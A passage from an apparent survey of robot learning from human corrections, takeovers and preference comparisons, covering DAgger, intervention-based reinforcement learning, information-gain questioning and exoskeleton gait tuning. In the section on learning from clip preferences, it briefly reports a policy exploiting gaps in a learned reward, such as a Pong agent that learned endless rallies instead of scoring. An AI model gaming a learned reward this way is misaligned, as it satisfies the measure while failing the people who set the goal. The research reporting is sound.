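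At the start of a correction, the robot could estimate the goal from where the person had gripped it and which way they had begun to move it. Adding the correction's timing improved this estimate, but only when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the path. When those were included, timing made the estimate worse. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the right hole. It is therefore most useful to a robot that has to respond before the person has finished correcting it.

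In the same study, a model based on seven properties of the robot's motion, including its direction and how easy it was to read, generally predicted interventions better than one based only on the path's efficiency. This casts doubt on the common assumption that efficiency alone explains why people intervene. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, so people may pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it still has to go.

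Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections to learn from what the robot did before each intervention as well as after it. The method turns each correction into a set of comparisons. As in earlier work, the corrected path counts as better than the one the robot would have followed. The method adds comparisons between moments before the person stepped in. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour kept getting worse until then, and another assumes that it improved for a while before getting worse.

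Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the goal, and those from before it were good for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, even with people whose corrections the system hadn't seen in training.

But learning from the timing of a correction depends on people paying attention. If the daughter looks up from making breakfast and grabs the arm, the timing may reflect when she looked up more than when the lift went wrong.

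## Corrections by takeover: training robot policies on human interventions

When a person takes over the controls, the robot gets a recording of what to do from the position where it went wrong, whereas after a push it has to work out what the person wanted. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain examples that start from such positions.

In intervention training, a person watches the robot attempt the task with its current policy. When the robot makes a mistake or is about to, the person takes over, gets the task back on track and returns control to the robot. After a batch of attempts, researchers retrain the policy on the new recordings and repeat the process.

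### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

The loop grew out of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method developed by Ross and colleagues. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the robot trains a policy on the recordings. The robot then tries the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each state it reaches. The robot trains a new policy on all the examples collected so far and tries again.

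One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Recording more laps by a human expert didn't improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were all much alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

DAgger also has a better worst case than behaviour cloning, whose extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length, T. For a policy that errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

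extra cost compared with the expert ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything afterwards. The formula comes from comparing runs in which the policy acts for different numbers of steps before the expert finishes the task. If the policy acts for 41 steps instead of 40, the only new risk is that it gets step 41 wrong, which adds at most u. Summed over every step, from a run entirely by the expert to one entirely by the policy, these increases come to at most u × T × ε.

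With a 1% error rate, 100 steps and a u of 1, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with at most 100 under the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning. Since no step can cost more than 1, the quadratic bound allows for failure at every step.

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the robot's mistakes. If the arm carrying the coffee drifts two centimetres towards the laptop, the expert can steer it back within a few steps, so u is small. If the arm drops the cup, nobody can recover and every remaining step is lost, so u can be nearly as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

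DAgger's bound also requires a low error rate in the situations the robot gets into, which may be harder to achieve than a low error rate in the situations the expert encountered. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the better bound depends on such assumptions and doesn't guarantee good performance from limited data.

### Giving the person the controls

In DAgger's simplest form, the expert labels states without controlling anything, so a driver would be turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this produces poor labels because people steer by reacting to what the car does. DAgger can also choose at random, at each step, whether the expert or the policy has control, but then the controls seem to lag and the driver may overcorrect.

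They let the person decide instead, which is why they call their method human-gated. The policy drives until the person thinks the car is in danger. The person then has full control until they choose to hand it back, and the system records their actions only during that time.

They tried this on a road where the car had to weave between parked cars. All policies started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and got roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy improved faster and more steadily at avoiding collisions and staying on the road than policies trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the driver had control less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to spoil the labels.

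Letting the person decide when to take over weakens DAgger's theoretical bound, though. The bound relies on labels for the states the robot reaches, and here the robot gets labels only where the person steps in. If the person misses an error, the robot gets no example of how to fix it.

A robot can also ask for help when it is uncertain, so that nobody has to watch it all the time. This works only if the robot can estimate how likely it is to succeed. Kelly and colleagues measured a policy's uncertainty by how much several networks disagreed about the next action, and estimated the acceptable limit from the uncertainty at the moments when the driver took over. But the networks can also predict the same wrong action, and then the robot wouldn't ask for help.

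### What to do with the recording

The simplest way to use interventions is to add the person's actions to the demonstrations and retrain, as Kelly and colleagues did. But the other examples can easily outweigh a few short corrections. If a robot has 100,000 recorded observation-action pairs, ten three-second interventions at 30 frames per second add only 900, or less than 1% of the total. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reviews some methods that therefore give corrections more weight. Counting each of those 900 pairs ten times would raise their share to about 8%, but would also give any mistakes in them ten times the influence.

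Copying ignores what the robot was doing before the person stepped in. Bıyık describes methods that treat this behaviour as bad, either by penalising the robot whenever someone intervenes or by treating its actions just before the intervention as violations of a rule. He objects that a uniform penalty loses information about what the person was trying to achieve. It can also penalise the wrong actions if the person steps in late.

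Bıyık's own group developed a method called MILE, which also learns from the times when a person could have intervened and didn't. It assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

chance of intervening = Φ(value of own action − value of robot's expected action − cost of intervening)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose the person's own action is worth 3 and the action they expect from the robot is worth 1. The probability that they step in is 84% if the penalty for intervening is 1, and 16% if it is 3.

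A person who does nothing is probably satisfied if intervening is easy, but inaction is much weaker evidence of satisfaction when intervening takes a lot of effort. The father in bed might find it exhausting to stop the robot, and a robot that underestimated this effort would mistake his inaction for approval.

### Combining interventions with practice

Copying corrections tends to limit a robot to what its teachers can do through the controls. With *reinforcement learning*, a robot can improve by trying actions and learning which ones lead to success. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches in a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

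After each attempt, people judge whether the robot succeeded. A second network, the *value function*, learns from these results to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty if failure is likely. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps, and after ten steps it predicts 80. The expected prediction was 90, so those actions were 10 steps better than expected. If the prediction had risen to 110, they would have been 20 steps worse than expected.

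The system labels each action good if this score exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise, except that a person's actions during an intervention are always labelled good. It then trains the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy runs with the label set to "good", which favours the kinds of actions that led to progress.

Compared with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso or folding mixed laundry, with about half as many failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the interventions. For box assembly, Amin and colleagues collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then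 rose to twice the starting level after the second. But for T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without interventions raised output by 50%. In another test without interventions, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues see interventions mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find by itself. They write that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts don't do it consistently well, and that it doesn't help with subtler qualities such as speed. Yet they label every correction as good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots for shops, keeps this rule.

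### When the correction is clumsy

This rule is risky for humanoids, according to *ROVE* (2026), a study from XPENG Robotics. To take over, an operator in a VR headset had to match the robot's pose as closely as possible while it waited. They then controlled its body and hands through motion capture, without feeling what it touched. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled a hand back before making any progress.

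The researchers therefore divided each intervention into an adaptation stage, when the operator is getting used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, when the task moves forward again. They put a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function learns low values for both the robot's error and the operator's fumbling.

They also made the value function optimistic. Suppose half the recorded attempts from a position took 20 more steps and half took 120. An ordinary value function predicts the average, 70. If better outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the prediction is 30, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Clumsy actions then look bad by comparison, so the policy learns to avoid them even if a person performed them.

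The robot had to wipe writing off a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. Over three rounds of data collection, its success rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts at the whiteboard and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at the toaster. A policy trained to copy the interventions did worse at both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it picked up the operators' hesitation.

The exact placement of the penalty may matter less than the study suggests. With other settings equal, moving it to the start of the intervention reduced success at the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three attempts out of 20.

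A correction can also be good in some respects and poor in others. Someone plugging in a charger might turn one joint of the robot's arm in nearly the same way every time and another quite differently, because the second hardly affects the result. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, built a method around this. They kept a fine-tuned π0.5 fixed and trained a small network to adjust its actions. A separate model predicts how a person would correct each action and how much such corrections vary in each dimension, such as the angle of one joint. The robot tries to maximise its reward while keeping this quantity small:

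average over dimensions of (robot's action − predicted correction)² / variance

If the standard deviation of corrections is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, the same departure from the prediction counts nine times as much for the first joint. The robot therefore stays close to human corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom to experiment elsewhere. On the charging task, corrections to the most variable joint varied about three times as much as those to the most consistent one.

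Zhao and colleagues compared this with two other ways of improving π0.5. RLT, which several of the researchers behind π∗0.6 helped develop, also learns from interventions but doesn't distinguish between dimensions. DSRL uses no human corrections. All methods got the same number of attempts, 90 on each real task and 45 in simulation. The table shows how often each succeeded:

| Task | π0.5 | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
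|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The charger and cloth scores cover only the final part of the task, where precision matters most. RLT also reached 97% on the charger when it had about three times as much data, so BEE's advantage there is mostly that it needs less data. The snack packet is better evidence for treating dimensions separately, because a version of BEE that treated them all alike did about as well as the full version on the charger but far worse on the packet.

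As in the humanoid study, copying the corrections made the policy worse, reducing π0.5's success with the charger from 90% to 63%. Copying is probably riskiest when the robot is hard to control or already good at the task, because a mediocre correction can then replace better behavior. The risk is lower when the robot keeps failing and the operator can control it well.

### Learning the reason for a correction

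Even a perfect correction shows a robot what to do in only one situation. If a person stops a mug from hitting the side of a coffee machine, the robot may not apply the lesson to another machine. Bahety and colleagues asked people to also explain each intervention in words, and used the explanation to find a rule that the robot could reuse.

An AI model that processes images and language identifies the objects involved and proposes a rule that states when it applies, such as when the mug is near the machine, and what to avoid, such as getting too close. The system checks that the rule scores the person's correction above the robot's behaviour before the intervention, and revises the rule if it doesn't. Later, when the rule applies, the robot generates several possible actions, predicts how each would move the objects and chooses the one with the best score, without any change to the original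 policy.

The robot needed five to eight corrections per task in simulation and three to six in the real world. On three real tasks, including loading a coffee pod, it completed 61.0% of the stages on average. The better of the two baselines, unmodified π0.5 and π0.5 fine-tuned on the same corrections, completed 35.1%. These percentages count stages, so the share of whole tasks the robot finished may be lower. When the objects were in new positions in a familiar scene, the robot's lead over unmodified π0.5 was not statistically significant.

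In simulation, the difference from copying was larger. With eight corrections, the robot succeeded in 84% of tests at placing a mug in a coffee machine, while copying succeeded in 28% with at least ten. In another test, a rule learned from a single correction prevented a collision with the machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. But the simulated robot could use the simulator itself to predict the results of its actions, and a real robot has to use a rougher model.

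The rules describe positions and can't directly express forces. "Keep the mug away from the handle" works well, but "Don't strain his shoulders" would need a rule about position that happens to have the same effect.

People can also correct a robot with words alone. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this. A person watches the robot fail once and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns that sentence into a small, timed adjustment that the robot reuses on later attempts.

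After researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it succeeded at picking up and placing a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials. One sentence for each group of ten failing trials raised that to 30 of 30, and the result was the same in a second set-up. But success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30, because the robot couldn't complete the steps and no small adjustment would fix that. In simulation, less than a quarter of the instructions on which two models failed involved a movement of the wrong size or strength. More often, the robot had misunderstood the instruction or chosen the wrong object. Other systems can use words to change the target or the plan, but their policies need training to do so.

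Even the right kind of sentence can cause failures if the robot applies it on every attempt. On a simulated microwave task, one correction fixed 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 attempts that had succeeded without it. Kwon and colleagues wrote all the sentences themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would judge the size and timing of a correction.

### What an intervention demands of an end user

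Bıyık argues that interventions suit ordinary users because people naturally stop or redirect a robot that is about to spill something. That is true of many household mistakes, but teaching by intervention requires a person to notice the error in time, know the right action and carry it out on the robot. A daughter supervising a robot as it lifts her father out of bed could fail at any of these.

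She would notice if the robot were about to drop him, but she can't see the strain on his shoulders. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger, and this applies even more to non-experts. She also can't make breakfast while she watches, and supervision can be nearly as much work as doing the job. While BEE was learning to align the cloth, the operator was in control 65% of the time.

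Suppose she does watch closely, and the robot has already learned the therapist's method B. B looks slow and awkward to her, so she takes over and finishes the lift with method A. The rule used for π∗0.6 would label her actions as good. Because she corrects the robot the same way every time, BEE would keep it close to her method. Even *ROVE*'s value function might score A higher, because it subtracts a point for every step and A is faster. These training methods can handle clumsiness to different degrees, but they don't detect when someone skilfully performs the wrong method.

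A specialist could help without touching the controls. In the π∗0.6 work, people judged each attempt on several quality measures to decide whether it counted as a success. A therapist could watch recordings of the lifts and mark those done with method A as failures, so that the value function learned to rate them poorly. The training process would also have to stop labelling every human correction as good, or the robot would keep learning A from the daughter's interventions.

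She also has to be able to control the robot. Amin and colleagues used expert operators, and the humanoid study shows that even skilled operators can struggle at the moment they take over. In that study, the robot could wait with the bread in its hand while the operator got into position, but the father can't hang halfway between the bed and a chair while his daughter puts on a headset. A stop button would be much easier to use, and the father could press it himself, but it wouldn't give the robot an example of what to do next, and the daughter would still have to finish the lift.

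## Preferences: what a robot learns from choices between behaviours

A person can choose between two behaviours without steering the robot's arm or taking over the controls in time, but she has to be able to tell which behaviour is better. For a task like lifting the father, that may be the hardest part.

After each choice, the robot uses the noisy-choice model and Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function she might have. It then asks another question or plans a path with what it has learned.

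### What one answer rules out

Suppose the user never makes a mistake and her reward is a weighted sum of two features. The robot shows her these two paths:

| Path | Laptop total | Tilt total |
|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | 0 | 2 |
| Over the laptop | 3 | 1 |

If she picks the path around the laptop, its reward must be higher:

2 × tilt weight > 3 × laptop weight + 1 × tilt weight

This simplifies to tilt weight > 3 × laptop weight. Both weights are negative, so she minds tilting less than three times as much as she minds passing close to the laptop. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and her answer rules out every pair of weights on one side of it. With three features, the boundary is a plane.

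The robot could then ask her to compare the path around the laptop with one that has a laptop total of 1 and a tilt total of 1. If she prefers the new path, she minds tilting more than she minds the laptop. The two answers together mean the tilt weight is between one and three times the laptop weight.

Wilde and colleagues used this method in their study of traffic rules for an industrial robot. They measured each rule's weight, or importance, in seconds. If a user accepts a route that breaks one rule once and saves 30 seconds, keeping that rule is worth at most 30 seconds to her. The robot began with routes that followed everyone's rules as strictly as possible, then offered alternatives that would be better under some of the weights not yet ruled out. It didn't need the exact weights, because many sets of weights lead to the same best route. Answers about one journey also helped with others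 that passed through the same zones.

Participants accepted the alternative in 44% of the questions on average. Their choices improved the robot's performance by 14%, but the remaining rules still made its journeys take 55% longer than with no rules. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept more alternatives, and newcomers gained more than people who had used the system before. The screen showed how long each route took and which rules it broke. This probably made the questions much easier to answer than a choice between two unlabelled movements.

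If a user clicks on the wrong route, this method permanently rules out her true weights. With the noisy-choice model, a wrong answer only makes the true weights less probable, and later answers can make up for it.

### How many answers it takes

A choice between two options gives the robot at most one *bit* of information, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. If the robot has 1,000 candidate goals, it needs at least ten perfect answers to tell them all apart, because nine can distinguish at most 512.

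If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries only about half as much information:

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

Singling out one of 1,000 goals takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At 0.53 bits per answer, that requires about 19 answers. A real robot will usually need more, because this calculation assumes that every question divides the remaining probability evenly.

Just three features with ten possible weights each give a thousand candidates, and six features give a million. A million candidates take only twice as many answers as a thousand, which is 20 if every answer is correct, or about 38 if one in ten is wrong.

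A demonstration shows what the person did at every step, whereas a comparison tells the robot only which behaviour the person chose. In his thesis, Bıyık calls this an important limitation, and much of his work is about choosing questions that make up for it.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot learns nothing from a question if it already knows the answer. It also learns nothing if the person can only guess. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, combine these two conditions in one formula:

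information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

The person's uncertainty is how unpredictable her answer would be even if the robot knew her weights. The robot doesn't know them, so it averages this unpredictability over the weights it still considers possible.

Suppose a robot is clearing plates from a table, and the user is equally likely to want it to move slowly or quickly. When the difference between two behaviours is obvious, she picks the one she prefers 95% of the time.

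| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 or 8 metres per second? | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Put the plate down or drop it? | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

As an example of a bad question, Bıyık and colleagues describe asking a person to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 when the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10. Nobody can see the difference, even though the question looks ideal because it splits the range in half.

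An earlier method, *volume removal*, tends to produce questions like this. It looks for the question expected to remove the most probability from the candidate goals, but it measures this before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same motion twice gets the highest possible score. Every candidate then predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so either answer halves all the probabilities and leaves their proportions unchanged. The method worked in practice only because the search usually settled on a different question first.

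Fifteen people tested the two methods on a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 tested them on a real robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions.

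Bıyık later put the saving at a factor of ten over the methods of the time, such as volume removal. The saving is this large partly because volume removal performed poorly. With simulated users, it led to more wrong answers than picking questions at random, and information gain led to only slightly fewer.

The robot chooses each question without planning the ones after it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if it picks from a fixed list, the robot can gain at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence by asking three times as many questions. They also give a rule for when to stop. Each question gets a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when every remaining question's penalty outweighs the value of its information.

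Letting people answer "about equal" also helps. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, a person gives this answer 46% of the time when two options are equally good and 22% of the time when their rewards differ by 2. In their simulations, allowing this answer led to fewer wrong answers, and the robot still learned from each "about equal" that the two rewards were close.

### A backflip nobody could demonstrate

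In the early 2010s, researchers began to use people's rankings to search for better policies, an approach called *preference-based policy search*. In the work that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes, people compared whole trajectories, the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, and the tasks were small, with about four degrees of freedom.

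Christiano and colleagues replaced the list of features with a neural network that scores each moment of behaviour. While the robot practises in a simulator, the system shows a person pairs of clips from its attempts, each one or two seconds long. The reward network learns to predict the person's choices, by maximising

sum over all comparisons of log P(the clip the person chose)

where P comes from the noisy-choice model. Meanwhile, the policy learns by reinforcement learning to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible, which produces new behaviour to ask about.

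Researchers used preferences between clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time. A person can't demonstrate the movement with their own body, because the robot has only one leg, and a reward function for a backflip is hard to write. But anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips themselves in under an hour. Their answers contain at most about 900 bits of information, enough to store a sentence of about 110 characters.

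The robot needed so little information because it learned mostly by practising. Across the study, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and game-playing programs did. Practising is easy in a simulator, but a real robot wears out, breaks things and needs someone to put the objects back.

The noisy-choice model allows almost no errors when one option is far better. If the rewards differ by 10, the modelled chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip could badly distort the reward function. To account for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means the chance of a wrong answer never falls below 5%.

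The system also has to keep asking questions as the behaviour changes. When it asked them all at the start, the reward network learned only part of the goal, and the policy exploited the gaps. In the video game Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Choosing pairs of behaviours on which several reward networks disagreed worked less well on some tasks than choosing at random. Disagreement is only a rough guide to how much an answer will reveal, and unlike information gain, it doesn't account for whether the person can answer.

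*Preference Transformer*, a follow-up from 2023, taught the same simulated robot a double backflip with 300 questions. Its reward network takes the whole sequence of movements as input. A network that scored each moment separately failed because it had no record of how many rotations the robot had completed.

Preferences have since worked for acrobatics on a real drone. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone in simulation to fly continuous vertical loops. One person judged 1,000 of 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for the rest. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The drone then flew the loops in the real world without further training. It also learned a vertical figure of eight for which nobody had written a reward function.

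The same person had written a reward function for the loops by hand, but it matched their choices only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties, when random guessing would match about 50%. Merk and colleagues think this is because people judge qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to put into a formula. Only one person made the choices, so nobody knows how often a second person would have made the same ones.

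### Adjusting a robot that already knows the task

The backflipping robot started with no skills, but a vision-language-action model can often do the task already, so a user may only need to change how the model does it. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of adjustment with π0.5. The robot makes a batch of attempts, the user picks her favourites, and the system retrains the model and repeats the process.

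This method never learns a reward function. It trains the policy in two modes, one that imitates the preferred attempts and one that imitates all the successful attempts so far. When the robot acts, the system exaggerates the difference between them:

new probability ∝ ordinary probability × (preferred probability / ordinary probability)^w

The number w sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose the robot lifts an object high in 15% of its ordinary attempts and in 30% of the preferred ones. The new policy lifts it high 30% of the time if w is 1, and 72% of the time if w is 3. The next batch then contains many high lifts, and the user can pick the highest.

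In this way, the robot can gradually reach behaviour that the original policy almost never produced. On a real arm that put a cube on a plate, Rho and colleagues got these results:

| What the user wanted | Before | After | Attempts judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher path | 10.7 cm | 19.8 cm | 150 |
| A faster finish | 19.8 s | 10.8 s | 150 |

In another test, the robot learned to throw about 4.5 times as far and still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most rounds. In simulation, though, moving the behaviour further from its starting point reduced the success rate by 20–30%.

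Picking the best few attempts from a batch can also give more information per attempt watched than comparing pairs. In simulation, each batch had 40 attempts, and the top 16 counted as preferred. There are about 63 billion ways to choose 16 attempts from 40, so one selection gives up to 36 bits of information, or 0.9 bits per attempt. Comparing attempts in pairs gives at most 0.5 bits per attempt if the person sees each attempt only once.

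The results are impressive but limited as evidence about ordinary users. Height, speed and distance are easy to measure, and the simulated tests used a fixed criterion of this kind to select attempts. Someone choosing the "gentlest" lifts would probably be less consistent. The robot also needed 100 demonstrations first, because π0.5 couldn't do the cube task at all without them.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons on a much larger scale to train a general reward model, which estimates from video how far any of 21 kinds of robot has got with its task. The training data contain over a million trajectories, many of them failures. Comparisons help with these because it is difficult to say how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better.

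The system made these comparisons automatically. It paired successes with failures, paired videos of the right task with videos of another task, and played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. Robots trained with the resulting model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots trained with the best alternative in each kind of test.

These automatic comparisons teach a model what a finished task looks like, but not that one user wants her coffee carried around the laptop and another doesn't care, because both would call the task finished. The robot still needs answers from the user to learn such preferences.

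### Ranking robots by comparison

Researchers also use comparisons to decide which robot policy is best. Different laboratories struggle to recreate exactly the same test, but one laboratory can easily run two policies one after the other in the same scene. In *RoboArena*, a project from 2025, evaluators therefore choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies without knowing which is which, and say which did better. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that 612 such comparisons at seven universities came closer to the ranking from an exhaustive evaluation than conventional tests at a single site did.

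The calculation is nearly the same as for teaching. Each policy gets a score, the noisy-choice model turns the difference between two policies' scores into the probability that one beats the other, and a computer finds the scores that best fit the results. *RoboColosseum* describes a newer set of tests of this kind, which can avoid some expensive trials by focusing on pairs whose order is still uncertain.

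Evaluators can also work from video. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people compare recordings of simulated robots and must explain each choice in writing, which made their judgements more accurate. *R2S-Eval* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which describes the two videos and then picks one. This saves time but is useful only if the model's choices match people's.

### What the answers leave out

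A person has to watch the behaviour before she can judge it. Cowling's ball demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average, so watching a pair of attempts of that length would take 34 seconds. At that rate, 19 answers would take about 11 minutes and 900 would take eight and a half hours. Shorter clips save time up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues found that people need a moment to understand any clip, however short. They also found that a longer clip gives the robot more information per answer but less per frame.

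The robot also has to produce behaviours for people to compare. Merker and colleagues showed people their options in simulation, because running arbitrary movements on a real arm is unsafe. A filter could block the dangerous movements, but then people would see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people would reject. The problem is worse for a lift. The robot can't safely demonstrate a bad lift on the father for his daughter to judge, and a simulation would need an accurate model of his body to show a painful one.

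When people choose between two paths, as when they push the robot, they don't give a reason, and the paths may differ in several ways at once. Bıyık and colleagues reduce this problem by favouring questions in which the two options differ mainly in one feature.

The robot also can't learn about anything that its questions never vary. If the cup stays upright in every option, the user's choices won't directly show how much they mind tilting. A robot without a feature for strain on the father's shoulders can't deliberately create two lifts that differ in strain. A neural network doesn't need a list of features, but it can also learn only from differences that appear in the clips.

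### Telling people what the question is about

Merker and colleagues' study, from October 2026, addresses some of these problems. Their robot has already been taught a little, for example through a few demonstrations, and has worked out which relevant features the person handled inconsistently. It discards what it learned about those features and keeps what it learned about the other relevant ones. It also assumes that unrelated objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. This leaves it uncertain mainly about the features the person handled inconsistently, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them.

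The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. Before showing two paths, it might say that it doesn't know how to handle the distance to the laptop and ask her to focus on that.

In simulation, compared with ordinary active questioning, discarding the unreliable conclusions improved the reward of the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the demonstrator had neglected two features.

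Twelve people then taught a simulated arm to carry coffee. The robot either discarded its unreliable conclusions or kept them, and it either explained its questions or didn't. Everyone tried all four combinations. In each, they answered ten questions for a task where the robot was unsure about the laptop and ten for a task where it was unsure about the distance to a person.

Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other, which makes sense because an explanation is most useful when the question is about the thing it mentions. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload. Answering questions took much less physical effort than guiding an arm did for a separate group of 12 in an earlier study (4 versus 32 on a 100-point scale), but the difference in overall workload wasn't statistically significant.

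However, people didn't clearly prefer having explanations. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to weigh everything together. The simulations partly support the second group. When the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. If someone judges two paths only by their distance from the laptop, the robot learns that she cares about the laptop, but not how much tilting she would accept to stay away from it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

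The study's design also favoured the method. The researchers told participants what goals to teach and showed them three good paths first, and they told the robot exactly which feature it was missing. A robot that misidentified the missing feature would discard something it had learned correctly and spend its first few questions relearning it.

### Getting more from each answer

Instead of asking better questions, the robot can ask for richer answers. Choosing the best of four paths carries up to 2 bits, and ranking all four carries up to 4.6, though the person has to watch and remember four paths. Bıyık describes several other types of answer:

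- **Strength of preference.** The person also indicates how much better one option is. In the coffee example, this could show whether she strongly prefers the path around the laptop or finds the two nearly equal.
- **Attributes.** The robot asks whether she would like more or less of something, such as speed. This gives it part of the reason for a choice.
- **Language.** She watches one attempt and says what to change, such as cutting the cake into larger slices. In Bıyık's work, this was almost twice as fast as pairwise comparison, partly because people had only one attempt to watch. Their choice of what to mention also shows what matters to them.
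- **Ratings.** She scores each attempt separately, for example as bad, good or very good.

Rankings can also help when several people teach the same robot. If the daughter wants a quick lift and her father wants a slow one, a single reward function may produce a speed that suits neither. Bıyık's group developed a method that learns several reward functions from a mixed set of rankings, so the robot can represent both wishes, though someone still has to decide whose it should follow.

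His group combined ratings with comparisons to tune the walking pattern of a lower-body exoskeleton. The wearer has to walk in the device to try each pattern, so every question takes a lot of time and effort to answer.

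## When the end user cannot judge the behaviour

The case for teaching by preference rests on the idea that people can judge how well a task is done even if they couldn't do it themselves. Most diners can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to make one. Bıyık writes that people often find it easier to pick the better of two robot movements than to guide the arm through the task. Picking does seem to take less effort, but it may still require expertise, depending on what the person has to notice.

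People can often say which of two robot behaviours they prefer without being able to tell which is better. The wearer of a robotic exoskeleton can feel at once which way of walking is more comfortable, so their answer is enough to decide between them. Someone choosing an artificial foot can feel how it rolls today, but may find out only years later that it has harmed their knee. A carer comparing two ways of lifting her father may never learn which one strained his shoulders.

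### Judging a walk by its feel

Exoskeletons suit teaching by preference because the wearer often can't demonstrate anything. Wandercraft's Atalante moves the legs of people who are paralysed, so they can't show it how to walk. There is also no obvious number to optimise, because researchers often tune walking aids to save the wearer energy, but the Atalante does the walking itself. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) found that wearers' energy use gave no indication of which gaits they preferred.

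After each walk, wearers said whether they liked it more or less than the one before. They compared only two walks at a time because people have trouble remembering more. Wearers could also ask for a longer or shorter step. The system kept a range of plausible curves relating comfort to step length. For each new walk, it picked one at random and tried the most comfortable step length on that curve. It therefore tried a wide range of step lengths at first and later stayed near the wearer's favourites.

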